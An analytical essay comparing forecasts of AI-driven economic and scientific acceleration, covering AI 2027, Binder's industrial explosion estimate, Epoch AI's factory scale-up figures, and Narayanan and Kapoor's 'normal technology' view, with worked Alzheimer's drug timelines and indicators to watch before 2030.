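Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build a factory. In the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI overcomes the limits on its own progress and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The United States and China then convert existing factories to make robots, as countries converted factories for war production in the 1940s, and by the end of 2028 they are making a million robots a month.

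Forethought, the research group behind *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calls this stage an industrial explosion. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide it into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories build more of themselves, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. Such rapid growth is much more speculative than the first phase because nobody has built the machines the last phase requires.

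In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder makes a more cautious estimate of how fast the American economy could grow if machines did all the work but production methods stayed as they were in 2017. Binder uses government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others that year, and finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

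Reinvestment would make growth this fast. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, since extra factories would have no workers. If factories could make robot workers, building more factories would be profitable. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. Growth would start more slowly because there are hardly any suitable robots yet. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

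Binder's calculation assumes no new technology beyond the AI and the robots. A tenfold increase in the output of existing machines wouldn't be an Apollo-scale leap, but it would make prototypes, test stands and power stations far cheaper. If the argument from Apollo is right, these are what hold leaps back.

The calculation depends on the assumption that AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. Binder argues that it could, because some remote jobs already demand spatial reasoning and quick reactions, but admits that current systems are not close to that. The tables show what a working factory buys, but not how long engineers would need to make a robot that can weld a difficult seam or repair another robot.

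Factories also take time to build. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that a new one usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. In a simple model where all output goes into new factories, an economy that would double in one year if factories opened immediately takes about a year and a half if they take one year to build, and two years if they take two. Epoch AI also finds that wars and similar shocks have made production of comparable goods grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. For well-established types of robot, that would mean doubling every 10 to 16 months. Binder's economy would need similar growth from its mines, chip plants and power stations.

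Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also emphasise physical work, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. American labour productivity has grown by 1.9% a year since 1988, and they calculate that research and development contributed 0.4 percentage points of that, or about a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment. They conclude that AI will matter most by doing ordinary jobs, and that this could make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as today.

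They also expect AI to do many ordinary jobs before it can take over research completely, because research involves much more than reasoning. They judge that reasoning alone is enough for six of the 14 tasks in an official job description for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important.

The one-fifth figure probably understates research's contribution to growth. When a company replaces its typewriters with computers, the accounts record more equipment, even though the change also depended on the research that produced the computer. A share of economic growth is also a poor measure of leaps, since Apollo contributed little to growth. Erdil and Barnett's point about laboratory work is stronger. They agree with the argument from Apollo that ideas are not enough, but they expect AI to do the building too.

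### How fast institutions adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor, who have also argued that AI could slow science, expect change to take much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite their enormous effects. They distinguish new AI methods from the products built on them and from the habits and organisations that must change before people benefit. The methods can improve in months, but in his slides on the paper, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to come "over decades". Electricity is a good precedent because factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors. Owners first had to rebuild the factories to suit the motors.

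Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, stands by this view unless the trend breaks, for example because AI begins to improve itself rapidly. That is a large exception, because the AI Futures Project expects this to happen in 2027. Narayanan adds that even then, no company's laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and the AI Futures Project's. But both sides could be right about different fields, since AI could transform mathematics within a year and still take twenty years to change hospitals.

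Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most, because if one state or country banned the robots, another would allow them and grow rich. This argument is plausible for steel and solar panels, which buyers can import, but less so for medicines, because a drug approved in one country still needs approval in others.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project recommended in *AI 2040* that the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Even with that delay, the economy in its scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. This slower scenario is still far faster than anything Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

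| Forecast | What happens, and when | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of biology in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | Experiments that must follow one another |
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | AI's share of AI research |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | A century of progress in a decade | How far thinking can replace other parts of research |
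| Binder | Physical output doubles about yearly once AI can do all human work | How fast machines can build machines |
| Erdil and Barnett | Growth perhaps ten times as fast, with no fixed date | How many ordinary jobs AI can do |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative effects over decades | How fast people and organisations change |

### A drug that stops Alzheimer's disease

Amodei expects AI to make Alzheimer's preventable, mainly by inventing better ways to measure what goes wrong in the brain. An easier goal is a drug that stops the decline in people with early symptoms. Scientists first have to find out what to block. Then they make a drug and test it, and start again if it fails:

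years needed = research + rounds × (making a drug + testing it in people)

Suppose powerful AI arrives at the start of 2028. Without its help, the research would take another 15 years and the first theory would turn out wrong, so there would be two rounds. The 15 years and the two rounds are both guesses. Making a drug takes about two years with the best current methods, and human trials and review take eight years at Eli Lilly's rates.

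| Assumption | Research | Rounds | Years per round | Total years | Drug arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 15 | 2 | 10 | 35 | 2063 |
| Reasoning replaces two-thirds of the experiments and picks the right theory first | 5 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 2043 |
| Robots double the speed of laboratory research | 7.5 | 2 | 10 | 27.5 | 2055 |
| Institutions halve the time for human trials and review | 15 | 2 | 6 | 27 | 2055 |
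| All three | 2.5 | 1 | 6 | 8.5 | 2036 |

Better reasoning helps most here because it avoids a failed round that would have taken ten years. With better reasoning, robots and faster trials, the drug arrives within Amodei's 5 to 10 years. If reasoning is a poor substitute for experiments, the drug is still almost 20 years away, even with robots and faster trials. A government could save six of those years by paying to test both theories at once, if the research had identified both. The assumption about robots is generous, since mice would still take as long to age.

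Amodei has a good argument for halving the time for trials, though that may look optimistic. Trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work. Lecanemab, which slowed patients' decline by 27%, took 18 months to reach its gap over a placebo. If patients decline at a steady rate, a drug that stopped the decline completely would reach the same gap in about five months. Regulators would still want to know whether the benefit lasted and whether the drug caused harm later, and better AI would not much change how long they chose to wait to find out.

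### How the forecasts have done so far

The AI Futures Project has made the most testable predictions, and its record is mixed. According to Second Thoughts, a website about AI, the group checked its 2025 scenario and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's boost to researchers was only 17% of what the group had predicted, while AI companies' revenue was 80% of the prediction and later exceeded it.

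After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this change may come from how people measure the speedup. Naam still considers the underlying forecasts far too fast, and cites data from inside Google and OpenAI.

The group's dates have moved a long way too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only slight changes in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By November the whole group expected a harder milestone, the superhuman researcher, in 2027. Even its most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup as large as the one it now infers from METR's report. If METR is right, the group was too confident that the speedup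 would be smaller.

Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. AI now meets part of his definition, which includes proving unsolved theorems. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. The definition also includes writing extremely good novels, but Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, still finds AI "remarkably bad" at writing. *AI #191* mentions a poll of Anthropic's staff in which 58% expected Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast about biology have probably not started, so nobody can check it yet.

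Erdil and Barnett's forecasts have been least accurate on mathematics, where AI took over much of the hardest research before it took over most ordinary jobs. But they based their argument on sciences that need laboratories, which mathematics does not. They also expected growth in computing to drive AI progress more than research by AI would. METR's conclusion that training computation does not explain the recent acceleration counts against that expectation, but outsiders cannot check the conclusion because METR removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report.

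Early evidence about adoption fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. In a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, 37% said AI contributed to their organisation's operating profit, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. This is weak support, because the forecast covers decades and is only in its second year. Binder's forecast has not been tested, because the kind of AI it assumes does not exist.

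### What to watch before 2030

| Question | Favours rapid change | Favours slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Can reasoning replace experiments? | About half of drugs aimed at new targets chosen by AI succeed in phase 2 | The share stays near 29% |
| Can it replace engineering tests? | A large new rocket engine qualifies after a few hundred firings | New engines still need thousands |
| Can robots build? | Robots put up and run a factory with few human workers | Most robots still repeat one task |
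| Do institutions adapt? | Regulators approve a new kind of drug within four years of its first human trial | Eight to ten years is still usual |
| Can AI do AI research? | A leading company could manage without human researchers by the end of 2028 | No company could |

The last row would settle the AI Futures Project's main forecast but not the argument from Apollo. If superhuman AI researchers existed by 2028, but in 2030 drugs still failed as often and factories still took as long to build as in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about the physical world so far, even though the trend had broken. Rapid improvement in both drug success rates and construction times would favour Amodei and Binder. If AI instead transformed warehouses and building sites well before laboratories, Erdil and Barnett would be right about the order.

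Electricity generation is one of the easiest figures to check, because governments publish it and AI companies cannot adjust it. American generation has recently grown by about 2 or 3% a year. Binder expects it to double in four years at the start of an industrial explosion, which would require growth of 19% a year.
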